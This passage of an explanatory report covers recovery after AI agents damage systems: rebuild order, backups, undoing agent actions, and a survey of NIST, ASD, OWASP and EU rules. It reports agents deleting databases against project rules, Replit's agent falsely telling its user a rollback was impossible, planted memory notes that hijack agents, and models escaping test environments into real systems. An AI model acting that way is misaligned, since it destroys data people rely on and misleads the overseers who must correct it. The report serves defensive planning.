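Recovering from an agent's mistake is probably quicker than recovering from ransomware. Ransomware groups attack backups on purpose, whereas none of the agents in the data accidents at PocketOS, Replit and the other organizations went looking for them. After a mistake, staff can also trust the machines the agent didn't touch, and they don't need to preserve evidence against a criminal, replace every credential or persuade customers that an intruder has gone.

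Ransomware victims are also a biased sample, because criminals succeed more often against organizations with weak defenses. The same weaknesses probably slow recovery, so a company with tested backups and separate accounts might recover much faster than Fenix24's clients.

Most everyday losses are small, too. Keepit, which backs up online office software, found that 90% of its customers' recoveries involved downloading individual files, according to Euro Security's *2026 Annual Data Report on SaaS Data Recovery*. In the same data, customers tested the recovery of identity systems, which delayed the recoveries in Fenix24's cases, only a quarter as often as that of office documents.

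DataTalks.Club recovered its database about a day after an agent deleted it, and PocketOS recovered its own after two days. For an agent that can delete only one database, these are better estimates of recovery time than Asahi's nine weeks. But both organizations had a provider that happened to have another copy, and neither had lost its logins, computers or hundreds of connected applications.

An agent that manages a company's laptops could need exactly the permission that the attackers used against Stryker. The Stryker attack is therefore the closest of these cases to an accident that an agent with broad permissions could cause, and the company's manufacturing took up to 29 days to recover. An accident might be somewhat easier to recover from, because Stryker also had to investigate an intruder. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that the difference would be limited, since tens of thousands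 of computers still need repair even when everyone knows the cause.

Agents may also leave less time to intervene. Asahi's intruder spent about ten days getting administrator rights and exploring the network, and Conti spent eight weeks. Better monitoring could have caught either of them in that time. An agent with broad permissions already has the authority it needs, so its first suspicious action may be the destructive one.

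If an outsider hijacks the agent, recovery loses most of the advantages it has after a simple mistake. Staff again have to find out which machines the intruder changed and which credentials they copied, and the intruder may well attack the backups. An organization should therefore estimate two recovery times for each agent, one for a mistake and one for a hijacking, and base both on everything the agent's account could reach.

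## Rebuilding from clean sources, and testing that it works

If staff know exactly what an agent or intruder changed, they can reverse those changes. Otherwise, a clean rebuild using only what they have reason to trust is safer.

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) advises waiting to rebuild until investigators have a basic idea of what the intruder wants and how the intruder keeps getting back in. Rebuilding sooner may alert the intruder and leave the same entrance open. An agent that made a mistake on its own can't be tipped off in this way, so staff can switch it off and start rebuilding immediately.

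### The order of a rebuild

Suppose an outsider hijacked the ferry company's agent while it held the administrator key, and nobody can tell which servers the outsider changed. The rebuild would go roughly like this:

1. Staff create an isolated environment, such as a new cloud account with no connection to the old one.
2. They download installation files from the software makers, check the digests, and reinstall the laptops they will use for the work. A hidden program on one old laptop could record every new password.
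3. They restore the identity service and replace its credentials.
4. They build the network, including firewalls and routes, from configuration files they have reviewed.
5. They build the platform that applications run on, including the deployment pipeline and the image registry.
6. They restore the data from the last clean point.
7. They install the applications from reviewed code or from images they have verified.
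8. They check each service by searching for traces of the intruder, comparing booking totals with card records, and buying a test ticket.
9. They reconnect services a few at a time and watch each one before adding the next.

The identity service needs the most care. *Runbook phases for Active Directory forest recovery*, from the backup company Commvault, tells staff to restore one domain controller in each domain and examine it before they restore any others. Commvault's *Manual Runbook Steps for Active Directory Forest Recovery* warns that restored controllers may pick up the old directory's corruption again if they can communicate with it, so they have to stay isolated from it throughout. Petri's *Cloud Isolation for Active Directory Forest Recovery* recommends restoring only the directory data and leaving behind the old operating system and anything hidden in it. Even then, an intruder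 who still controls one administrator account in the restored directory can take over again.

An agent with an administrator's rights could also make a rebuild necessary without any attacker, by accidentally running a script that spreads corrupt data. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* lists this mistake by an administrator among the causes of a directory-wide failure.

NIST's newest recovery guide, a draft for manufacturers, also describes restoring software and data from different places. In one scenario in *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), an unauthorized command reaches a factory's control system. Recovery involves reinstalling the engineering software and then loading the controller's program from a protected backup.

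Dependencies determine the order. The ticket site needs its database, and the database needs the login service. With enough staff to work on several services at once, the time until service x is back is:

T(x) = d(x) + max T(y)

Here d(x) is the hours of work on service x itself, and y stands for each service it depends on. Suppose the login service takes 10 hours of work, the database 6, the payment link 3 and the ticket site 2. The database and payment link both need the login service, and the ticket site needs the database and payment link, so the site returns after 2 + max(16, 13) = 18 hours. Each hour saved on the login service would bring the site back an hour sooner, but repairing the payment link faster would not help.

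Some dependencies are circular. Staff may need their company login to open the vault that holds the backup password, but need the backups to restore that login. They have to find such loops beforehand and break them, such as by keeping a printed copy of the password in a safe. Network scans will not find dependencies that run through people, which Bartock and colleagues also warn about. For example, an employee may email a result from one system to a colleague who types it into another.

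No single order suits every organization. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery Guide* offers its own steps as a template to customize.

### Finding the last clean point

The last clean point is the latest moment when staff have good reason to believe the data was still sound. To find it, they look for the earliest trace of the intruder, preferably in logs the intruder couldn't edit, and choose the newest backup from before that time. They then examine that backup in the isolated environment. If they find traces of the intruder there too, they try an older backup.

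A break-in may have happened before its earliest trace. An intruder who first appears in the logs on the 12th may have arrived on the 9th, so staff should choose a backup that predates the first trace by some margin or check the backup more thoroughly.

Checking every backup can take a long time, but staff can find the newest clean copy much faster with a binary search. With 30 nightly copies, they test one from the middle. If it is clean, they continue with the later half, and if it isn't, with the earlier half. This takes at most five tests, compared with up to 30 if they check in order. The method works only if the damage stays visible in every later copy. An intruder who removes the traces after a week could make a compromised copy appear clean.

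Restoring an older backup loses more data, but software and data don't have to come from the same date. Staff may still be able to use bookings from a backup made after the break-in if they install fresh copies of the programs and can check the bookings against card records.

Many databases keep a log of every change, so staff can load last night's backup and replay the log until just before the harmful command. In the original ferry accident, a change log stored out of the agent's reach would have reduced the loss from 600 ticket sales to almost none. This method works better for an agent's mistake than for an intrusion, because the logs usually record the exact time of the agent's command.

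### Restoring 400 terabytes

A larger company might have 400 terabytes to restore. Copying that much data takes about 22 hours at 5 gigabytes a second, or about nine days at 500 megabytes a second. Recovery also involves other steps, but companies sometimes count only the copying time.

The table below uses ten hours for identity because Fenix24's responders needed about that long to get one login service clean enough to trust. The other hours, except those for copying, are assumptions.

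| Step | Hours at 5 gigabytes a second | Hours at 500 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment, installation files and laptops | 8 | 8 |
| Identity | 10 | 10 |
| Network and platform | 12 | 12 |
| Copying the data | 22 | 222 |
| Applications | 16 | 16 |
| Checks | 24 | 24 |
| Reconnection | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 (about 4 days) | 300 (12.5 days) |

A connection ten times as fast makes the whole recovery only three times as fast. A company that already has the fast connection would gain more by shortening the other 78 hours.

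The order of copying also matters. If the essential services need only 20 of the 400 terabytes, the company can copy those first over the slow connection in 11 hours and have those services running again within 89 hours. That is sooner than it could restore everything over the fast connection.

These totals assume that the first backup is good. If it fails the checks, copying and checking another one adds 46 hours on the fast connection and 246 on the slow one. The real speed may also be well below the connection's rated speed, since it depends on the slowest of the backup storage, the network and the new disks. A company can only measure the real speed by restoring a large amount of data.

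### Four kinds of test

Bartock and colleagues recommend a mix of exercises and tests. A problem is easier to deal with during a test than in a real emergency, though companies are tempted to avoid tests because they can disrupt operations. The costs in this table are rough estimates for a medium-sized company.

| Test | What success shows | Cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | People know who decides and whom to call | Half a day for a dozen people | Whether any backup or script works |
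| Restoring one file | A readable backup exists | Less than an hour; easy to automate | Speed with large amounts of data, and whether the programs still run |
| Restoring one service | Its data, software and settings work together | A day or two for a small team | What happens when the login service and network are down too |
| Rebuilding the essential services from nothing | The order works and the recovery time is realistic | Several days for many people, plus spare servers or cloud capacity | How an active intruder would interfere |

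A discussion exercise is more useful if somebody plays the opponent. Bartock and colleagues suggest taking one member from each team to create realistic obstacles for the others. At the ferry company, that person could announce halfway through that the agent has also deleted the staff's accounts.

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database while working on the wrong server. According to GitLab's public review, the regular backups had been failing because the backup program didn't match the database version, and the emails reporting the failures never got through. GitLab recovered from a copy that the engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. An earlier attempt to restore one file from the regular backups would have exposed the fault and might have spared GitLab a great deal of trouble.

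Only a rebuild from nothing tests the whole sequence. Financial supervisors already require something close to this from some banks. In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a scenario in which a cyberattack had got past every preventive measure and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked. The central bank concluded that banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them. The Bank of England's CBEST program, in which hired testers attack banks' live systems, is at least as realistic, but it mainly tests whether a bank can detect and stop an intruder.

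The evidence on untested plans comes mostly from individual cases and practitioners' experience. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, a post by Cisco's security research group, writes that a plan nobody has opened for a few years will probably not work. One example is the team that expected its rebuild to take 30 minutes and needed two days. No public study appears to have compared recoveries at similar organizations with and without tested plans. Still, the plans in these cases failed in similar ways, and a company can cheaply check its own backups for the same faults.

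### What agents leave behind

Rebuilding a server doesn't reset an agent that stores its memory elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information from one task to the next. This information includes memories, task lists, permissions, credentials and the triggers that start an agent without a request. The 435 works in the survey deal more with storing and retrieving this information than with governing or recovering it.

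Suppose the ferry agent saved a note that the "tickets-old" database is unused, then deleted the database. Staff restore it and restart the agent, which reads its note the next night and deletes the database again. An attacker can plant such a note in one session so that it takes effect weeks later. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary.

Staff can restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the first harmful action, or start the agent with an empty one. With an empty memory, the agent has to relearn how the company does things, which is usually acceptable after a hijacking. Standing instructions and tool lists are easier to handle because staff can keep them in a code repository and review changes to them as they would changes to code. The tool list deserves particular attention because one altered entry could send the agent's requests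 to an attacker's server. Recording which model the agent ran on also helps, because if the developer has since replaced it, the agent may behave differently with the same instructions.

The code the agent wrote is a harder problem. If the agent has its own identity in the repository, staff can list every change it made since the last clean point, but people may have built on those changes. If the agent altered the refund calculation on Monday and two engineers extended it on Tuesday, removing the agent's change breaks the engineers' work.

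*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this problem on text files, comparing three ways of undoing an agent's edit, in some cases after another person had also changed the file. Restoring the old copy always erased the other person's work. A merge, which removes only the agent's edit, preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where the edits overlapped, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created could also delete a row somebody else had added. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed.

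The experiment used small files and no simultaneous edits, so real repositories will be messier. But it shows that restoring a backup isn't the best remedy when an agent has worked alongside people for weeks. Official guidance doesn't yet cover such cases. In May 2026, NIST was still planning its recommendations for incidents that AI systems cause by malfunction or misuse, according to the slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

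### Undoing an agent's actions one by one

Staff would need far fewer rebuilds if they could reverse an agent's actions individually. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact reversal: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could restore its database.

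Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 115, about a fifth, in the most restrictive class, which includes tools that send messages to outsiders. The ratings are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, only 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved to a more restrictive class, so the true share in the most restrictive class may be higher than a fifth.

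One way to undo an agent's actions is to save checkpoints as it works. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that records the agent's working context and files together at every step. An agent that gets stuck can restore both from an earlier checkpoint, keeping a short summary of what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without the system and 87.8% with it.

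Restoring only part of the state helped little or did harm. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the files but not the agent's context, GPT-5.4 succeeded 65.9% of the time. When they rewound the context but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, presumably because the agent no longer knew how the files had changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in systems that restore files but leave running programs in their later state.

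AgentRewind can't undo anything outside its own folder, such as a network request. A restored agent can even repeat such an action, because the restore erases its record of it. In *ACRFence* (2026), restored agents repeated a completed action in all ten trials, while agents that weren't restored did so in none.

Transactions avoid some of this by delaying outside effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent edits a shadow copy of the data, while its messages and other outside requests wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends what is in the outbox or discards it all. Chen and colleagues tested the system on 45 workflows designed to end in a violation, such as posting a summary that contained a secret from the logs. It stopped all 45, while versions of existing defenses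 stopped 14. The median rollback took about four milliseconds.

The researchers used 45 workflows of their own and tested rollback on only five sequences of actions. Holding back effects until the end also doesn't suit every task. The ferry agent can't delay a server restart that later steps depend on. Cordon can record a message it has already released, but can't take it back.

Once an action has had effects outside the system, the remaining option is a compensating action, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. The idea comes from databases, where a long job can be split into small steps, each with a compensating action prepared in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while planning the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which has a list of everything done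 so far. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, and the model may get either wrong. For common operations such as payments, compensating actions that are prepared in advance and tested by people would be safer.

An agent may also fail to notice that it needs to undo anything. Suppose it orders a refund and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the payment went through, trying again pays the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created faults like this in 12 simulated business workflows. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the runs that had no fault. They recovered from the fault in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in about 21% of such runs when they simply retried.

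Most of that failure disappeared when each request carried a key and the service ignored any duplicate request with the same key. With this protection on all 12 workflows, the commercial models recovered 97.2% of the time. The keys helped much less when a fault interrupted a job with several steps. On four such workflows, agents that only retried never recovered, with or without keys, while agents that first checked what had happened recovered in about a quarter of runs.

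The simulated services are simpler than real ones, and the test covered only 12 workflows. But the size of the improvement suggests that a company should examine the services its agents use before looking for a better agent. Service owners can protect against duplicates for all agents with one change, and the protection doesn't depend on an agent's judgment.

Undoing an agent's actions also doesn't correct what caused them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These proportions may not carry over to server administration, because the tasks were mostly research questions and the ratings came from a model. But the ferry agent's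 note about "tickets-old" poses the same problem.

### Should agents help with the recovery?

The main argument for using agents is speed. Excluding them completely would make some recoveries much slower, because a rebuild involves thousands of small, well-defined tasks and logs can be too long for people to read. When Hugging Face used an AI model to analyze its attack logs, the work took hours instead of days.

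The agent that caused the incident is a poor choice for the recovery work, at least until staff have restored its memory and instructions. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a problem was flagged in 31% of cases, but no response removed the underlying error. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. Staff can still ask the agent what it did, because its answer may point them to the right logs, but they shouldn't treat that answer as a record.

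A different agent with a clean memory is safer, but if planted text hijacked the original agent, that text is probably in the logs, and the new agent could follow the same instructions when it reads them. An agent that analyzes logs should therefore have no power to change anything. Another agent can write rebuild scripts and test them in the isolated environment, where a mistake only wastes time. People should keep control of the remaining backups, the new administrator credentials and the decision to reconnect, since a mistake with these could leave nothing to restore from or let the intruder back in.

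A company also needs to be able to recover without any agents. Its AI provider may be unreachable, or staff may have switched off every agent because they don't yet know which ones an attacker controls. If agents have maintained the servers for two years, perhaps nobody on the staff has ever rebuilt one. The company should therefore run at least one full rebuild test with all the agents off.

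## What guidance, standards and law ask of organizations that deploy agents

No official document appears to require a full rebuild test before an organization gives an agent broad permissions. Guidance on agents focuses on limiting their access. The most detailed rules on recovery are EU laws for banks and essential services, which apply whether or not an agent caused the outage.

### The guide from six agencies

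The most direct advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guide tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The guide recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, increasing the agent's independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw its access. But it doesn't make that decision depend on how quickly the organization could recover.

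Appendix A lists 18 security prerequisites for organizations to meet before they implement agents. Four of them limit what an agent can reach and for how long:

- Each role gets only the minimum access it needs.
- Permissions cover exact resources, operations and periods.
- Credentials that expire when the job is complete replace permanent ones.
- Extra rights for a subtask end as soon as the subtask does.

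Another item calls for organizations to plan incident response and regularly test both the plans and the response teams. Most of the other items are about secure software development, such as checking outside components and modeling likely attacks.

Scoped identity is therefore well covered, but the appendix doesn't name mass rotation, immutable infrastructure or a rebuild test. Expiring credentials partly replace rotation, but they don't help with signing keys or with older credentials that an intruder might reach through the agent. A company could satisfy the requirement for a tested response plan with a half-day discussion exercise and still not know whether its backups work.

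The main text goes somewhat further, advising organizations to test procedures for recovering from an agent's compromise and to be able to return an agent to an earlier version whose behavior they trust. It also recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval for system resets and the deletion of critical records. Until standards mature, it says, organizations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That priority is clear, but the guide sets no recovery time and describes no restore test, so there is no way to check whether a company has met it.

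Some of these gaps have a reasonable explanation. The six agencies want organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and ordinary security guidance already covers backups and recovery. The UK agency, one of the six, has published detailed advice on backups that ransomware can't destroy. A reader who treats Appendix A as a complete checklist would miss this guidance.

The guide is voluntary. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that organizations using agents "are encouraged" to review it and adopt its security measures.

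### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026 the US agency NIST, with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices and covers incidents in which an agent acts outside its instructions. "Super intelligence" means AI in this document. A September executive order told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

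*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) connects the document to a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organizations' systems. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

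| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build the readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, preserve and study evidence. 6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before letting agents run again |
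| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Share information with the public |

The preparation stage comes closest to the four preconditions. It lists least privilege, zero trust, credential management and "clean recovery baselines" (known good states to return to) among the established security practices an organization should already have. It also adds measures for agents, such as using single-use infrastructure where possible. This resembles immutable infrastructure because each machine is discarded after its task, but the agencies recommend it to stop agents from coordinating without permission, since a discarded machine can't hold a message for the next agent.

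Organizations should also write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, build a way to enforce it automatically, and be able to stop an agent quickly. OpenAI, for example, took five and a half hours from the first alert on July 19 to begin stopping its tests. Staff should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, and design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, such as an administrator key forgotten in a file.

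The recovery stage has a single practice, which covers when agents may run again. OpenAI would have benefited from it in early July, when it resumed its tests too soon after rebuilding the package service. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The ferry company, however, has to recover its bookings as well as decide when to switch the agent back on.

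Under the document's definition, an incident occurs only when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, because nobody requested it and the project's rules forbade it. The deletion at DataTalks.Club probably wouldn't, because the owner let the agent run the command. The definition also excludes hijacking, because NIST treats actions that result from planted instructions or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. Those actions fall under ordinary rules for security incidents. The distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but a recovery plan has to cover all of these cases.

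### The organizations on the receiving end

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October document leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is partly a complaint about the document's audience, since its practices are addressed to whoever runs the agents. But Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and in the preparation stage, organizations should create a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

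Such a channel helps only if the victim knows whose agents have broken in. The link to OpenAI didn't emerge until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A reporting channel at OpenAI would have done little for Hugging Face before then, so Parnes has a point. Victims need their own plans for evicting an agent that they can't identify or switch off.

The SANS Institute drew nine questions for organizations from the lessons of that case. One is whether the response plan covers a supplier's internal test breaking into the organization's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the organization owes its customers. Another is whether the organization could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no sign of tampering. If it can't prove this, it has a stronger reason to rebuild.

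After intrusions at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, CISA urged potential victims to tighten access controls and arrange authorization in advance, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). Arranging authorization presumably means deciding beforehand who may disconnect a system, so responders don't have to find an executive to approve it during an intrusion.

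### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has three other projects that could eventually give companies more precise instructions, none of them aimed mainly at recovery.

The agent identity project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems with technology companies and publishes guides to them. In the February 2026 paper that proposed the project, Booth and colleagues also asked how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, but there appears to be no finished guide yet. A guide would help with scoped identities and possibly with rotation, but it wouldn't cover backups or rebuilding.

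The control overlays could cover all four preconditions. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalog of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements. Federal agencies must apply a baseline set, which is larger for systems whose failure would do more harm, and many companies use the catalog voluntarily. An overlay adjusts the set for one kind of system. NIST is preparing one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but neither had a firm publication date in April 2026, according to Claw Times, which relays research by the Cloud Security Alliance. The alliance advised companies to compare their deployments with NIST's existing AI risk framework instead of waiting for the overlays.

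The catalog already contains controls close to each precondition:

| Precondition | Closest control in SP 800-53 | Part of a federal baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped identity | Least privilege (AC-6) | Yes, for moderate- and high-impact systems |
| Mass rotation | Changing credentials at set times or after set events (IA-5) | Yes, but with no test of replacing all of them at once |
| Immutable infrastructure | Starting components from a known state and ending them after use (SI-14) | No |
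| Tested clean rebuild | Full recovery to a known state as part of a contingency test (CP-4(4)) | No |

An agency can therefore run a high-impact system without testing a full rebuild, although it must back up the system and test parts of its recovery plan. NIST could close this gap for agents by including two existing controls, SI-14 and CP-4(4), in the overlays, at least for agents with control-plane authority.

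The third project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, which NIST published in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. Under the Cybersecurity Framework, organizations should protect and test their backups, and check a backup's integrity before restoring from it. The framework describes outcomes and lets each organization choose its methods and recovery speed, so two companies could both report following it even if one needs a day to recover and the other a month.

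### The OWASP list and the European standard

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance for software developers, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. It ranks kinds of risk, so a company can't comply with it as it would with a standard. The ten are:

1. Hijacking of the agent's goal
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privileges
4. Compromised components from suppliers
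5. Unexpected execution of code
6. Poisoned memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

For the third entry, which covers scoped identities, OWASP recommends permissions that are limited to one task and expire. For rogue agents, it recommends a way to shut them down and revoke their credentials, then a return to a trusted baseline and a person's approval before they resume. Like NIST's seventh practice, this advice is about restoring the agent. Addressing all ten entries would make an agent much safer, but they don't explain how to recover a deleted database.

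*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), from the European standards body ETSI, builds on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to retirement. The standard requires organizations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. It also requires them to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, and to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. It recommends, but does not require, that they be able to restore a known good state.

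That division is odd, because a recovery plan that can't restore a good state isn't much use. Still, an organization that claims to meet EN 304 223 must have tested a recovery plan, which is more than Appendix A calls for. Organizations have to adopt the standard only if a contract or regulator requires it.

### EU rules on recovery

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the software research group of the same name) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 17, 2025. They must limit access to what approved tasks require, set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, and periodically test whether they can restore from backups. When they restore backup data on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original system. After an incident, they must check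 that the restored data is correct.

DORA also requires financial companies to test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. It doesn't mention agents, but giving an agent administrator rights over a bank's payment system could well count as such a change. If regulators agree, the bank would have to test its recovery plans because of the change. That would be close to a readiness check, though DORA doesn't clearly require the test to happen before the agent starts work.

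More detailed rules under DORA require companies to have methods for replacing stolen or damaged cryptographic keys. This is the closest the binding rules come to requiring mass rotation, but it covers only keys and sets no time limit. The same rules require a separate account for each employee and each member of a supplier's staff. That requirement was written with people in mind, but a bank would have a weak case for excluding agents from it, because the rules also require companies to limit shared accounts as far as possible and keep users identifiable.

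NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers far more organizations, mainly medium-sized and large ones in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. The ferry company is probably covered if it operates ships in the EU and is at least medium-sized. Exact duties depend on the country, because each EU country has to turn the directive into national law. The deadline was October 17, 2024, but many countries missed it. Covered organizations must have access control, backup management and disaster recovery. The most important ones face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

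A 2024 implementing regulation spells this out for cloud providers, data centers and some other digital businesses. They must control access by people and by other systems, which would include agents. They must also store backups outside the network of the system they protect, regularly test whether they can recover from them, and have rules for changing and revoking compromised cryptographic keys. A backup attached to the live volume, like those the PocketOS agent deleted, wouldn't meet the storage rule by itself.

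DORA and NIS2 both define an incident by its effects on systems, data and services, so the same duties apply whether an agent misread a name, an outsider hijacked it or an engineer pressed the wrong key. This definition suits recovery better than the October document's, since staff often have to start restoring service before they know the cause. For a significant incident, NIS2 also requires the organization to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

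The EU AI Act regulates AI specifically but requires less here. Its main duties for deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, apply only to high-risk systems. Deployers of these systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. None of these duties requires deployers to back up their data or test recovery.

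These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. But in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate.

Most agents that run servers will fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. That category includes AI that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply. An agent that removes the ferry company's idle disks does neither. The company could therefore face stricter duties for software that screens job applicants than for an agent that can delete all fourteen of its databases.

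### The White House timetable

The next set of standards covers very few organizations. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The timetable carries out voluntary commitments the companies made at the White House in September.

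The ferry company therefore won't have to do anything by January 31, and neither will most other organizations that use agents. The standards may not cover credentials or recovery. If they do, customers could benefit indirectly, because several of the six companies sell agents and decide what permissions those agents request by default.

### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Scoped identity | Mass rotation | Immutable infrastructure or backups | Tested clean rebuild |
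|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate guide with Appendix A | Voluntary | Recommended | Omitted; recommends expiring credentials | Omitted; recommends rollback of the agent | Omitted; recommends testing incident response |
| NIST, CISA and NSA practices | Voluntary | Recommended | Credential management in general | Single-use infrastructure where possible | Clean baselines and recovery drills |
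| NIST agent identity project | Voluntary; proposal | Main subject | Asks how to revoke and update agents' keys | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| NIST agent overlays | Voluntary for companies; in development in April 2026 | Control available | Partial control available | Control available | Control available |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary; draft | Recommended | Credential management in general | Protected, tested backups | Integrity checks before restoring |
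| OWASP list | Voluntary | Recommended | Revoking a rogue agent's credentials | No general backup rule | Trusted baseline for the agent only |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Required for conformity | No test of it | No specific rule | Tested recovery plan required for conformity |
| EU DORA | Binding on financial companies | Access limits required | Methods for replacing compromised keys required | Separate systems for restoring backups required | Yearly recovery tests required, but not from nothing |
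| EU NIS2 | Binding through national law | Access control required | Rules on compromised keys, for some digital businesses | Backups required; off the network for some digital businesses | Disaster recovery required; restore tests for some digital businesses |
| EU AI Act, deployer duties | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| White House control standards | Voluntary commitment by six companies | Due January 31, 2027 | Due January 31, 2027 | Due January 31, 2027 | Due January 31, 2027 |

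Mass rotation has the weakest support in the table. Several documents call for managing credentials or replacing compromised keys, but the three EU laws set no deadline for replacing all credentials and don't require organizations to practice it. A bank could meet DORA's rule with a sound procedure for replacing one key and still take six weeks to replace 5,000 credentials, as Cloudflare did.

How much of this is binding depends largely on a company's sector and location. A European bank has to test its recovery every year. A small American software company like PocketOS falls outside both DORA and NIS2 unless it does business in Europe that those laws cover, and the guidance on agents is voluntary. PocketOS's customers, such as the car rental firms that lost their bookings that Saturday, could still demand a restore test in their contracts.

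## Should readiness be a condition for broad permissions?

Under a contract that requires a restore test, a supplier must prove it can recover before a customer depends on it. A readiness check would similarly require an organization to show how quickly it could undo damage caused by an agent before granting the agent broad permissions. Some people consider this too lenient, and others would rather restrict the agent.

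### Three positions

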